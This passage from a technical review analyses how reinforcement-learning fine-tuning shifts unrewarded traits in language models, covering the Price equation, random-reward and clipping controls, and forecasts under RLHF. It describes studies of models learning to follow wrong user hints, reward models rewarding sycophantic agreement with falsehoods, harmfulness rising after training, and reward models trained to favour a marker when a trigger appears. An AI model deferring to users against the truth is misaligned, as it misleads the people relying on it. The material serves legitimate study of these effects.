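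The normalised estimates nevertheless had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes, higher than in the frozen experiment. Nearly all of that correlation came from the first pair of checkpoints, whose changes were so large that even a rough estimate would lie close to the line. Without that pair, the correlation was 0.90. For the five controls, which changed much less, it was 0.81 with every pair included. A correlation across features of very different sizes is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any one estimate.

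The average size of transmission was 55% of the average measured change for the five features with positive correlations with reward, but only 2% for the five with negative ones. Selection and transmission conflicted most clearly for feature 27505. Its correlation with reward before training was 0.26, and selection favoured it, but its level fell because the network began to activate it less on the same completions.

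The team checked this result without using ω at all. They sampled 512 new completions from each of the two checkpoints and computed three averages:

- A: checkpoint 0's completions, scored by checkpoint 0
- B: checkpoint 3's completions, scored by checkpoint 0
- C: checkpoint 3's completions, scored by checkpoint 3

B − A is the selection term, since only the completions differ, and C − B is the transmission term, since only the scoring network differs. For feature 27505 the two methods gave:

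| Run | Selection, from ω | Selection, fresh samples | Transmission, from ω | Transmission, fresh samples | Total change, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.100 | +0.097 | −0.151 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| 2 | +0.108 | +0.106 | −0.161 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
| 3 | +0.096 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

The agreement is surprisingly close for samples equivalent to 6 to 12 completions. Normalising was essential in the third run, where the original formula would have given a total change of only −0.015.

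The same ratios gave poor estimates for feature 22996, one of the controls. In the first run, the estimated selection was −0.054, while the fresh samples gave −0.140, with a 95% interval from −0.166 to −0.113. In the third run, even the sign was wrong: the estimate was +0.009, and the fresh samples gave −0.042. The team could not have used the effective sample size to tell which feature's estimate to distrust, because it depends only on ω and is the same for every trait. Elvira and colleagues point out that the same weighted samples can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. A few completions are enough if the likely completions at the later checkpoint all have similar scores, but not if their scores vary widely.

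For checkpoints this far apart, the fresh-sample check is the better way to separate the two terms. It needs 1,024 completions and no probability ratios. But the two terms still depend on the spacing between checkpoints. The selection term here scores both sets of completions with checkpoint 0's network, so measuring selection and transmission after each update and summing each one might give different totals. The team did not run that comparison.

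### Cost and reach

The main procedure uses 1,536 completions for each pair of checkpoints, with 512 for the estimate from ω and 512 from each checkpoint for the direct measurement. Over 20 updates, that is 30,720 completions per run, six times the 5,120 generated for training.

Some of this sampling is avoidable. Soubki and colleagues drew new samples from a checkpoint each time it appeared in a comparison, which kept the comparisons independent. Reusing one sample per checkpoint would cut the total to about 21,000. It would also measure the change over the whole run more precisely, because the errors at the intermediate checkpoints would cancel. If the scores vary by similar amounts throughout, adding up 20 independent differences gives an error about 4.5 times as large as comparing the first and last checkpoints directly.

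Closely spaced checkpoints are most valuable early in training, when the policy changes fastest. In work on a related problem, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on completions from its initial checkpoint and used token ratios to correct for the difference between that checkpoint and the current policy. The correction stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Half is a reasonable rough threshold for adding checkpoints, though a trait with widely varying scores may need a higher one.

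Soubki and colleagues tested the estimator only on models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, in runs of 100 and 20 updates, with completions of at most 256 tokens. Larger models with long reasoning would be a much harder test. The cleaner of the two feature experiments relied on freezing the first half of the network, which would often be impractical in real training.

The 15 features also have no established meaning. The team chose them for their correlation with reward and didn't need labels to test the estimator, so nobody knows whether feature 27505 relates to a behaviour people care about. Researchers could find out by collecting the passages where a feature is most active and asking a language model what they have in common, as *Qwen-Scope* describes. After training that changes every layer, they would need to repeat this at a late checkpoint, because the Qwen Team trained the autoencoder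 on the original model's activations and the same feature may no longer respond to the same things.

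## Finding out whether the reward caused the change

The Price equation shows how a trait changed during training, but not what caused the change. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because they varied how useful it was for the model to follow the user's hints and kept almost everything else the same.

### Following hints because it pays

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with half a billion parameters, on sums with four answer options. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 for anything else. In five conditions, each prompt included a guess from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. In a sixth condition, the prompts included no guess. Every run had 100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight completions per question, and they ran each condition with three seeds.

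For a given seed, all six conditions used the same questions and answer options in the same order. A question with a correct hint in the 25% run also had a correct hint in the 50%, 75% and 90% runs. The five conditions with hints therefore differed in little besides hint accuracy, so a large difference between their results is good evidence that hint accuracy caused it.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation after training. In the other three conditions, D_t, which measures how much a wrong hint sways the answer, ended near zero.

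Simple arithmetic explains the dividing line. Suppose a model can't do the sums. It picks the hinted option with probability h and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three. If hints are right with probability p, its expected reward is

R = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)/3

| Hints right | Guessing | Always copying the hint | Always avoiding the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
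| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Copying the hint earns more reward than guessing in exactly the three conditions where the models became deferential, so deference was rewarded even though the reward formula doesn't include hints. A model that was good at sums would have less to gain, since copying raises reward only if the hints are more accurate than the model's own answers. This model was small, and the limit of 16 tokens left it almost no room for intermediate steps, so its accuracy was probably low.

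When hints were right 10% of the time, the best simple strategy was to avoid them, which would have produced a D_t of −0.33. The models didn't learn this, perhaps because avoiding the hint earned only 0.05 more than guessing, while copying it earned at least 0.25 more than guessing in the conditions where it helped.

GRPO compares eight completions to the same prompt, so the hint is right for all eight or wrong for all eight. The update favours copying the hint when it is right and discourages copying when it is wrong. A model that can't do the sum can't tell these prompts apart, so it learns whichever habit the updates favour on balance. Every hint in the evaluation is wrong, so copying gets no reward there, although the reward identifies correct answers perfectly in both training and evaluation.

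The 25% condition is a particularly useful control because it has prompts with hints and the same reward function, but copying the hints yields no more reward than guessing. D_t stayed near zero in this condition, so training on prompts with hints was not enough to make the model deferential. The close match between the covariance estimate and the measured change, described earlier, is not evidence about what caused the change.

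### Direct and indirect selection

In the toy policy, the trait rose because it was more common among good actions, but adding it to a bad action would not have changed that action's reward. Changing a model's answer to the hinted letter does change the reward if the hint is right and the original answer was wrong. Soubki and colleagues call both cases trait hitchhiking. Biologists would call the first indirect selection, in which a trait changes because it is correlated with something else that matters, and the second direct selection, in which a trait changes because of its own effect.

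The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard method for separating the two in 1983. It regresses each individual's relative reproductive success on several traits at once. For a language model, the probability ratio ω takes the place of reproductive success. With two traits, y and z, the slopes b_y and b_z are the solution to a pair of equations:

Cov(ω, y) = b_y Var(y) + b_z Cov(y, z)

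Cov(ω, z) = b_y Cov(y, z) + b_z Var(z)

The second equation is Frank's formula from earlier, in which b_y Cov(y, z) is the indirect part of the change in z and b_z Var(z) the direct part. Suppose y is 1 for a correct completion and z is 1 for a flattering one, and an update has these effects:

| Completion | Share before | ω |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 35% | 1.2 |
| Correct and plain | 15% | 1.2 |
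| Wrong and flattering | 15% | 0.8 |
| Wrong and plain | 35% | 0.8 |

The share of correct completions rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of flattering ones from 50% to 54%, so their covariances with ω are 0.10 and 0.04. Each trait has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Solving the equations gives b_y = 0.4 and b_z = 0, so the whole rise in flattery of four percentage points is indirect. If a learned reward model also rewarded flattery, so that b_z was 0.2, flattery would rise by nine points, five of them directly.

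The method fails if it leaves out a trait that matters. A researcher who recorded only flattery would get a slope of 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 and wrongly conclude that training had favoured flattery itself. Including the missing trait but measuring it badly only partly corrects this error. If 10% of the correctness labels were wrong at random, the slope for flattery would be 0.06 instead of zero. Errors of this size do occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives on MATH-500.

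A slope of zero doesn't prove that a trait has no effect, either. If we regressed reward on both copying and correctness in the hint experiment, the slope would be 1 for correctness and 0 for copying, because the reward is just correctness. Yet copying did earn reward, by making answers correct. The trait in the toy policy would also have a slope near zero once the regression included quality, although that trait has no effect. Regression can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers have to change the trait itself, as the double rewrites in *RATE* do, or change how much reward it earns, as the hint experiment did.

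It also helps to check what the reward program accepts in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a faulty checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The checker was meant to reward correct answers regardless of language, but the error made the reward depend on language. Scoring a sample of completions with a second checker can reveal this kind of problem.

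### Changing the reward, the seed or the training method

A more general test is to replace the reward with a coin toss and keep everything else the same. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert points out that of the rewards he and his co-authors tried, only the random one produces advantages that don't depend on what the model writes. It is as likely to push a completion's probability up as down, whatever traits the completion has. If a trait changes just as much under random rewards as under real ones, the information in the real reward probably isn't the cause.

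Deliberately rewarding wrong answers is a less clean control. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Spurious Rewards* that many wrong labels are close to the right value, so training on them still rewards mostly sound reasoning. The model also has to write an answer that the checker can read. A separate control addresses this second problem by rewarding any answer in the requested format. Gupta and Joshi recommend running both random-reward and format-reward baselines on more than one family of models.

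The random-reward control needs several seeds, as the real reward does, because random updates cancel out on average across runs but can still change a trait in a single run. If each of 100 updates moved a trait up or down by half a percentage point at random, the total change would have a standard deviation of five points.

Runs can also differ in how far they move the policy from the starting model. Suppose that after 100 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.5 for the policy trained on the real reward and 0.02 for the one trained on random rewards. By the bound given earlier, a trait scored from 0 to 1 could have moved by up to 50 percentage points in the first policy but only 10 in the second. A smaller change in the second would be weak evidence that the real reward mattered.

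A fairer comparison uses checkpoints at the same distance from the starting model, for example step 10 of the real run and step 100 of the random one, if both have a divergence of 0.02. If the trait has changed equally at both, the change may be a general effect of moving away from the starting model. If it has changed by different amounts, the difference can't be explained by one run having moved further. The policies may still differ in other ways, since one may have changed its reasoning and the other its punctuation.

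Supervised training on the same prompts tests whether the change needs reinforcement learning. Researchers can sample completions from the starting model, keep the correct ones and train a copy of the model to imitate them. In the hint experiment, if the starting model guessed and the hints were right 90% of the time, 90% of its correct completions would match the hint. A copy trained on them would probably learn to follow hints too. That result would mean that the model deferred to hints because they were linked to correct answers in the training data, and that GRPO was just one way of learning that link.

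A second copy should imitate the same number of completions, chosen without regard to correctness. This shows how much extra training alone changes the trait, which can be a lot. In the subliminal-learning experiments described earlier, one model's preference for dogs fell, and a control run whose teacher had no preference produced half as large a drop.

### A trait that rose under random rewards

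When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, which should have no consistent effect on accuracy or any other trait. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with incorrect labels and 13.8 with a reward for format alone. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model, and random rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

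The team also tracked an unrewarded trait, code reasoning. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to maths problems contained Python code, although the model could not run it. This share rose gradually to 95.6% with random rewards. With correct rewards, it rose sharply, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Someone who compared only the start of training with an early checkpoint could easily have concluded that the correct reward favours code.

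Code reasoning seems to explain much of the gain in accuracy. Before training, the model got 60.9% of answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Averaged across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. When the researchers gave the format reward only to answers without Python, that reward no longer improved the model. However, rewarding incorrect labels with the same restriction still produced the full gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

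Shao and colleagues suspected that code became more common under a random reward because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of completions can move the policy.

### How clipping can favour likely answers

GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the completions, so the algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when it was generated. Clipping sets a range for this ratio, typically 0.8 to 1.2. It removes updates that would move the ratio further outside the range but keeps those that would bring it back.

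With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally common while a token's probability is inside the band. Only downward pushes remain once it rises above the band, and only upward ones once it falls below. Wu and colleagues show why this favors tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 85% can fall below the bottom of its band, at 68%, but can't rise above the top, which would be 102%. Clipping can therefore raise its probability but never lower it. A token at 50% has a band from 40% to 60% and can leave it on either side.

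The same asymmetry applies more weakly to a choice with a probability of 65%, the starting rate of code reasoning. Its log-odds must fall by 0.54 to reach the bottom of the band, at 52%, but rise by 0.65 to reach the top, at 78%. If its log-odds move at random, the choice will reach the bottom more often and get more upward pushes. Choices below 50% will reach the top more often and get more downward pushes. Clipping can therefore make a common habit more common even if the reward is unrelated to it.

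To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other setups they took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and never clipped. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the rise in code reasoning and accuracy. But they also found that unclipped runs varied a lot between seeds, and some improved by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in February 2026 they revised the abstract to name clipping bias as the explanation.

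Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea without a language model, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, but a basic policy-gradient method without clipping did not. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Performance stayed flat under two methods that follow the true gradient more closely, while GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. So even though clipping can bias the policy in a consistent direction, the outcome can still depend heavily on chance.

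### The replies of July and December 2025

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but disagree about what clipping amplifies. In their July 2025 reply, they argue that the model had memorised MATH-500 and that clipping helped it retrieve the answers. Their evidence of contamination, described earlier, is strong. They also compared the model's answers before and after training, scoring the overlap in text from 0 to 1. On MATH-500 the overlap was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. But the overlap was also higher with random rewards on the longer calculations among their newly generated problems, at 0.25 against 0.19 with correct ones, so random rewards may simply change answers less than correct ones do.

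The two accounts are compatible. Clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which might be writing code on one problem and recalling a solution on another.

In a December 2025 reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that clipping explains the accuracy gains from random rewards. They repeated the random-reward training with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They also calculated that, for a typical completion, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed.

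The calculation is less decisive than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a random direction each time and tends to cancel, while a consistent bias adds up. A random push 17 times as large as the bias would shrink to roughly the size of the bias when averaged over about 300 independent completions. The clipped and unclipped runs are better evidence, but their results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, and both teams found large differences between runs.

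Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping. Training then became unstable, and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test, didn't show similar gains. The team concludes that model strength matters more than contamination. These results weaken the case that contamination fully explains the gains but don't rule it out, because the team notes signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher.

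The paper's theory of why strong models benefit from random rewards can explain why their training is smoother, but not why their accuracy rises. The theory is based on how much advantage correct completions lose when rewards are random instead of accurate. In a group of 16 completions, the expected loss is 4 units if eight are correct, and only 1.75 if 14 are. But in both cases the correct completions lose all the advantage an accurate reward would have given them, so on average training doesn't push the model toward them.

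Gupta and Joshi, in their October 2026 survey, consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But the studies agree that a training algorithm can change how a model behaves even when the reward contains no information, whether or not the model also gets better at mathematics. For anyone measuring unrewarded traits, this is more useful than the dispute about accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, clipping steadily reduced the variety of the model's answers, and that variety increased without clipping.

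Clipping can't explain the deference in the hint experiment, because Soubki and colleagues used no clipping and took one step per batch. They also used no KL penalty in those runs.

### Length as a side effect of the formula

Another part of GRPO can change the length of answers. The version that Wu and colleagues used applies length normalisation, which divides each completion's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. This discourages a long wrong answer less than a short wrong one with the same advantage, and reinforces a long correct answer less than a short correct one.

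Consider a toy policy with four equally likely completions. Two are correct and have 200 tokens each. The other two are wrong, with 100 and 300 tokens. Correct and wrong completions therefore have the same average length, so the reward gives no reason to prefer long answers. The advantages are +1 for the correct completions and −1 for the wrong ones. Without length normalisation, suppose the update adds 0.2 times the advantage to each logit. With it, suppose the update also multiplies this by 200 and divides by the number of tokens:

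| Completion | Before | After, without normalisation | After, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens (each of two) | 25% | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 25% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 25% | 20.1% | 21.9% |
| Average length | 200 tokens | 200 tokens | 205 tokens |

The average length rises only because of the formula, and with other lengths it could fall. If the average rises, traits that are more common in long answers, such as hedging or repeated checking, could rise too. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops both length normalisation and the division by the standard deviation, so repeating a run with it would test whether those two steps matter.

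The experiments on internal features used length normalisation, unlike the hint experiment. Their trait scores were peak activations, and a longer completion has more chances to reach a high peak, so some of the measured change in the features could reflect a change in completion length. Comparing completions of similar length would show how much.

### Matching the pattern to a control

Several of these causes can act in the same run, so a result that fits one row of the table doesn't rule out the other causes.

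| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|
| The trait rises only where it helps to earn reward on the training prompts | Direct selection, even if the formula never names the trait | Vary how much the trait pays and keep the questions the same |
| The trait rises with the reward, but editing it in a completion leaves the reward unchanged | Indirect selection through a correlated trait | Rebalance the training data to remove the correlation |
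| The trait rises under a simple checker, but a second checker rejects the answers that show it | An error in the reward program | Repair the checker and repeat the run |
| The trait moves the same way under random rewards in most seeds | Clipping or another part of the algorithm | Take one gradient step per batch, or use a method without clipping |
| The trait moves in different directions under random rewards | Chance | Run more seeds with both the real and the random reward |
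| The trait changes more under the real reward, but that policy has also moved further | General drift from the starting model | Compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence |
| The trait also rises when a copy imitates correct completions | A link between the trait and correct answers in the data | Imitate completions chosen without regard to correctness |
| Answers get longer although correct and wrong ones have the same average length | Length normalisation | Repeat the run without it |
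| The change appears in one model family or on one old test | Habits or answers learned in pretraining | Use a second model family and newly written questions |

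## Predicting the change before training

The Price equation alone can't forecast a change in a trait, because the probability ratio ω depends on the later checkpoint. Soubki and colleagues point out that a forecast needs a "closure", an extra assumption that supplies what the equation leaves unspecified. The reward is the obvious source of one. If we know how training converts rewards into probability ratios, we can score completions from the starting model and calculate the change before the first update.

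### From rewards to probability ratios

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. They assume that training finds the best possible policy and can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. For one prompt, the derivation goes like this:

1. Define a policy Π*(a|x) = Π_ref(a|x) × exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's completions, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
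2. Take logarithms to get r = β log(Π*/Π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute this for r in the objective. For any policy Π, the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(Π‖Π*).
3. The first part is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if Π equals Π* and positive otherwise, so Π* is the best policy.

The ideal policy's probability ratio is therefore exp(r/β)/Z, which contains only the reward and the starting model. For a trait scored from text, putting this ratio into the Price equation gives

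change in trait level = mean over prompts of Cov(exp(r/β), s) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the starting model's completions to each prompt. Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here, so their exp(βr) is exp(r/β), and a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the same solution with β as it is used here.

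For a yes-or-no trait, let p be the share of the starting model's completions that have it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among completions with the trait, and m₀ the average among those without it. Then

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Equivalently, the odds of the trait are multiplied by m₁/m₀. When optimisation is weak, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which leads to a much simpler formula:

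change ≈ (1/β) × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

Suppose 20% of completions have the trait and earn 0.1 more reward on average. The change is about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / β, or 0.016/β. To see how long the approximation lasts, suppose also that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that completions with the trait are correct 60% of the time and the others 50%:

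| β | Rise, weak-optimisation formula | Rise, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 points | 0.16 points |
| 1 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.04 | 40 points | 3.1 points |

The exact rise levels off because the ideal policy soon gives only correct answers. Of the starting model's completions, 52% are correct and 12% are correct and have the trait, so the trait can't rise above 12/52, or 23.1%. With a right-or-wrong reward and a β as small as 0.04, the forecast for each prompt is the trait's share among the starting model's correct answers.

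Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This equivalence doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained this way moved about equally far from the starting model regardless of the reward's original scale. A forecast for GRPO should therefore use a rescaled reward, though the scale will still drift as the policy changes.

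With eight completions per prompt, dividing the summed products by eight instead of seven makes the estimated covariance 12.5% too small on average.

### Why strong optimisation can reverse the direction

The exponential gives very high rewards far more weight than an ordinary average does. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that is always 1 for answers with the trait. The other answers usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. Suppose one in 100 of those others earns 10, and the starting model shows the trait half the time. Answers with the trait have a higher mean reward, 1 against 0.1, so under weak optimisation the trait rises:

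| β | Trait level of the ideal policy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.1% |
| 5 | 53.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% |

By β = 1, nearly all the probability has moved to the rare answers that earn 10. If a sample includes 64 answers without the trait, there is a 53% chance that none of them earns 10, and a forecast from that sample would then have the wrong sign at β = 1.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the direction of the change can't reverse on a single prompt, because m₁ − m₀ has the same sign as the difference in success rates. The average over prompts can still reverse, since strong optimisation changes the policy most on prompts that the model rarely gets right. Suppose the trait appears in half of the answers to each of two prompts. On the easy prompt, answers succeed 75% of the time with the trait and 85% without it. On the hard prompt, the rates are 12.5% and 7.5%. Weak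 optimisation makes the trait slightly rarer on average, but strong optimisation makes it 4.7 points more common.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

To measure the reward gap for sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a mistaken view from the user. The view was either a hesitant suggestion or a challenge to the model's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). They sampled 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in 64 of them and to correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers.

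On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with a falsehood had a higher mean reward than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. These shares don't determine whether overall sycophancy would rise, because a few prompts with large reward gaps could outweigh many with small ones. The even split into 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers also doesn't reflect p, how often the model agrees without being told to. Some of the difference in reward may come from style, because the team didn't control for length or tone.

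The team then tested the direction of change with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The change also has an exact formula, N × Cov(s, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of the given answer. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and less sycophantic on the others.

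Using the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers guaranteed some of this success. But the gaps came from one model's instructed answers, and the selection used another model's uninstructed answers, so the result does show that the measurement carries over between models. The evidence from actual training is more limited. A model trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but this was one pair of checkpoints with no control for the reward.

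If a learned reward model perfectly fits the choices of the people who compared the answers, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model will on average score them lower than corrections.

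Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They did not test this.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

The same formula gives the penalty needed to keep agreement from rising. For each prompt with a false belief, subtract λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with it, where

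λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Without the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting the penalty λ also multiplies them by exp(−λ/β), which exactly cancels the increase. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the unpenalised ideal among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.1, λ is 0.088 at β = 1 but only 0.018 at β = 0.1. Using the whole gap as the penalty would be about right in the first case. In the second, it would cut the trait from 20% to 9.9% and give up more reward than necessary.

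The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that already agrees too often will keep doing so. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt also takes a lot of computation, and the values may not suit new prompts. The team therefore proposes a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement steady but lets agreement rise on some of them.

They tested neither version, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Any version needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may reinforce responses that the detector misjudges or shift the pressure to other traits.

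### Safety after training on verifiable rewards

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same covariance to examine whether rewarding correct answers makes a model less safe. The paper assumes the model first chooses a "token path", roughly a line of reasoning, and then writes the answer. Each path has a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. If these two chances are statistically independent across the starting model's paths, the covariance is zero at every β and safety doesn't change.

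Zero correlation isn't enough, because it is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if the safest paths have intermediate success rates, the correlation can be zero and strong optimisation will still move the model away from them.

If independence fails, the team shows that the change in safety on a prompt is at most the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average of (ω − 1)² over the starting model's paths. This bound is loose. If each path always succeeds or always fails and β is small, the divergence is 1/q − 1, where q is the starting success rate. The bound then allows a shift of 33 percentage points on a prompt that the starting model solves 90% of the time, and any shift on one it solves 50% of the time.

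A more basic problem with applying this theory to harmful requests is that its prediction depends on treating each prompt separately. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task. Every answer to a harmful request then earns the same reward, so the ideal policy leaves those answers unchanged. The safety concern is that training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to answer harmful requests, so any claim about how those answers will change has to rest on experiments.

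The team compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. One classifier scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and another labelled each answer harmful or not. The average score changed by −0.019 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.006) across six models trained with verifiable rewards, and rose by 0.828 across two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The share of answers labelled harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

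The average for verifiable rewards hides changes that partly cancel. These are the results on I-BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets with 1,000 prompts, for the models that started from a chat model:

| Trained model | Harmfulness score | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR1, 7B, verifiable rewards for code | 1.448 → 1.195 | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B, verifiable rewards for maths | 1.448 → 1.552 | 14.3% → 17.1% |
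| Cho and colleagues' 32B, verifiable rewards for maths | 1.091 → 1.348 | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| OpenThinker, 32B, supervised | 1.091 → 1.767 | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| s1.1, 32B, supervised | 1.091 → 2.277 | 9.9% → 50.3% |

The rise of 0.257 for the 32B model trained with verifiable rewards is nearly five times its standard error, so the sampling of prompts and answers is very unlikely to explain it. CodeR1's fall of 0.253 almost exactly offsets this rise in the average. On the four smaller sets, the 32B model's changes were within the noise.

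Much of the fall in the share of harmful answers came from two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no chat training. The original model gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails prompts, and the two trained versions gave them to 52.6% and 38.0%. Improvement from such a poor start is weak evidence about whether a chat model keeps its safety training.

The team's significance test also covered only an increase in harm. Its p-value of 0.971 gives no evidence of an increase, which is weaker than evidence of no change. The confidence interval is more informative, but it describes an average over these particular models and can't rule out harm to any one of them.

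Supervised training did much more damage to the same 32B starting model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The supervised models learned from worked examples in other data sets, about 114,000 of them for OpenThinker, while the reward-trained model practised on standard maths problems. The supervised models also improved far more. On a 2024 competition test, they reached 60.0% and 53.3%, while the reward-trained model rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, one more problem out of 30. Training that barely changes a model has less chance to make it unsafe, so a fairer test would compare models with similar KL divergences or similar gains in accuracy.

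### Training that stops early

The forecast describes the best possible policy, and real training usually stops well short of it. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32B model. At that value, the best possible policy would almost always be right on any problem the starting model can sometimes solve, but training raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

A forecast for a training run of limited length needs a speed as well as a destination. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, borrows an equation from population genetics:

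change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2 × c × g × p(1 − p)

Here p is the current share of completions that show a behaviour, g is its reward advantage in within-group standard deviations, and c is a constant that depends on the training setup. The factor p(1 − p) appears because GRPO can only adjust what it samples. At the same reward advantage, a behaviour in 1% of completions gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in 50%. The shift in log-odds under the ideal policy doesn't depend on p, so stopping training early leaves rare traits furthest from their ideal shift.

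Reflection measured p and g from a few dozen groups of completions before training and fitted c to one completed run. Across 318 runs, predictions from a version of the equation for the reward itself correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Forecasts based only on the starting model's best reward in several attempts correlated at 0.46.

These figures are for rewards. For unwanted behaviours, the company claims only that the equation predicted whether they would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It used these predictions to adjust the reward to discourage rigid answer templates and needless formatting.

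An experiment in *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) suggests that much of a reward model's preference can fail to reach the trained policy. The team trained reward models to prefer a distinctive marker, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a trigger. The reward models' preference for the marker was 0.48 and 0.53 in two settings, but the trained policies' log-probability of the marker shifted by only about 0.08 and 0.12. The team describes this as 17–23% transmission, which is hard to interpret because the two quantities have different units. In the ideal policy, a reward gap of 0.48 would shift the log-odds by roughly 0.48/β, so full transmission would equal 100% only if β were 1.

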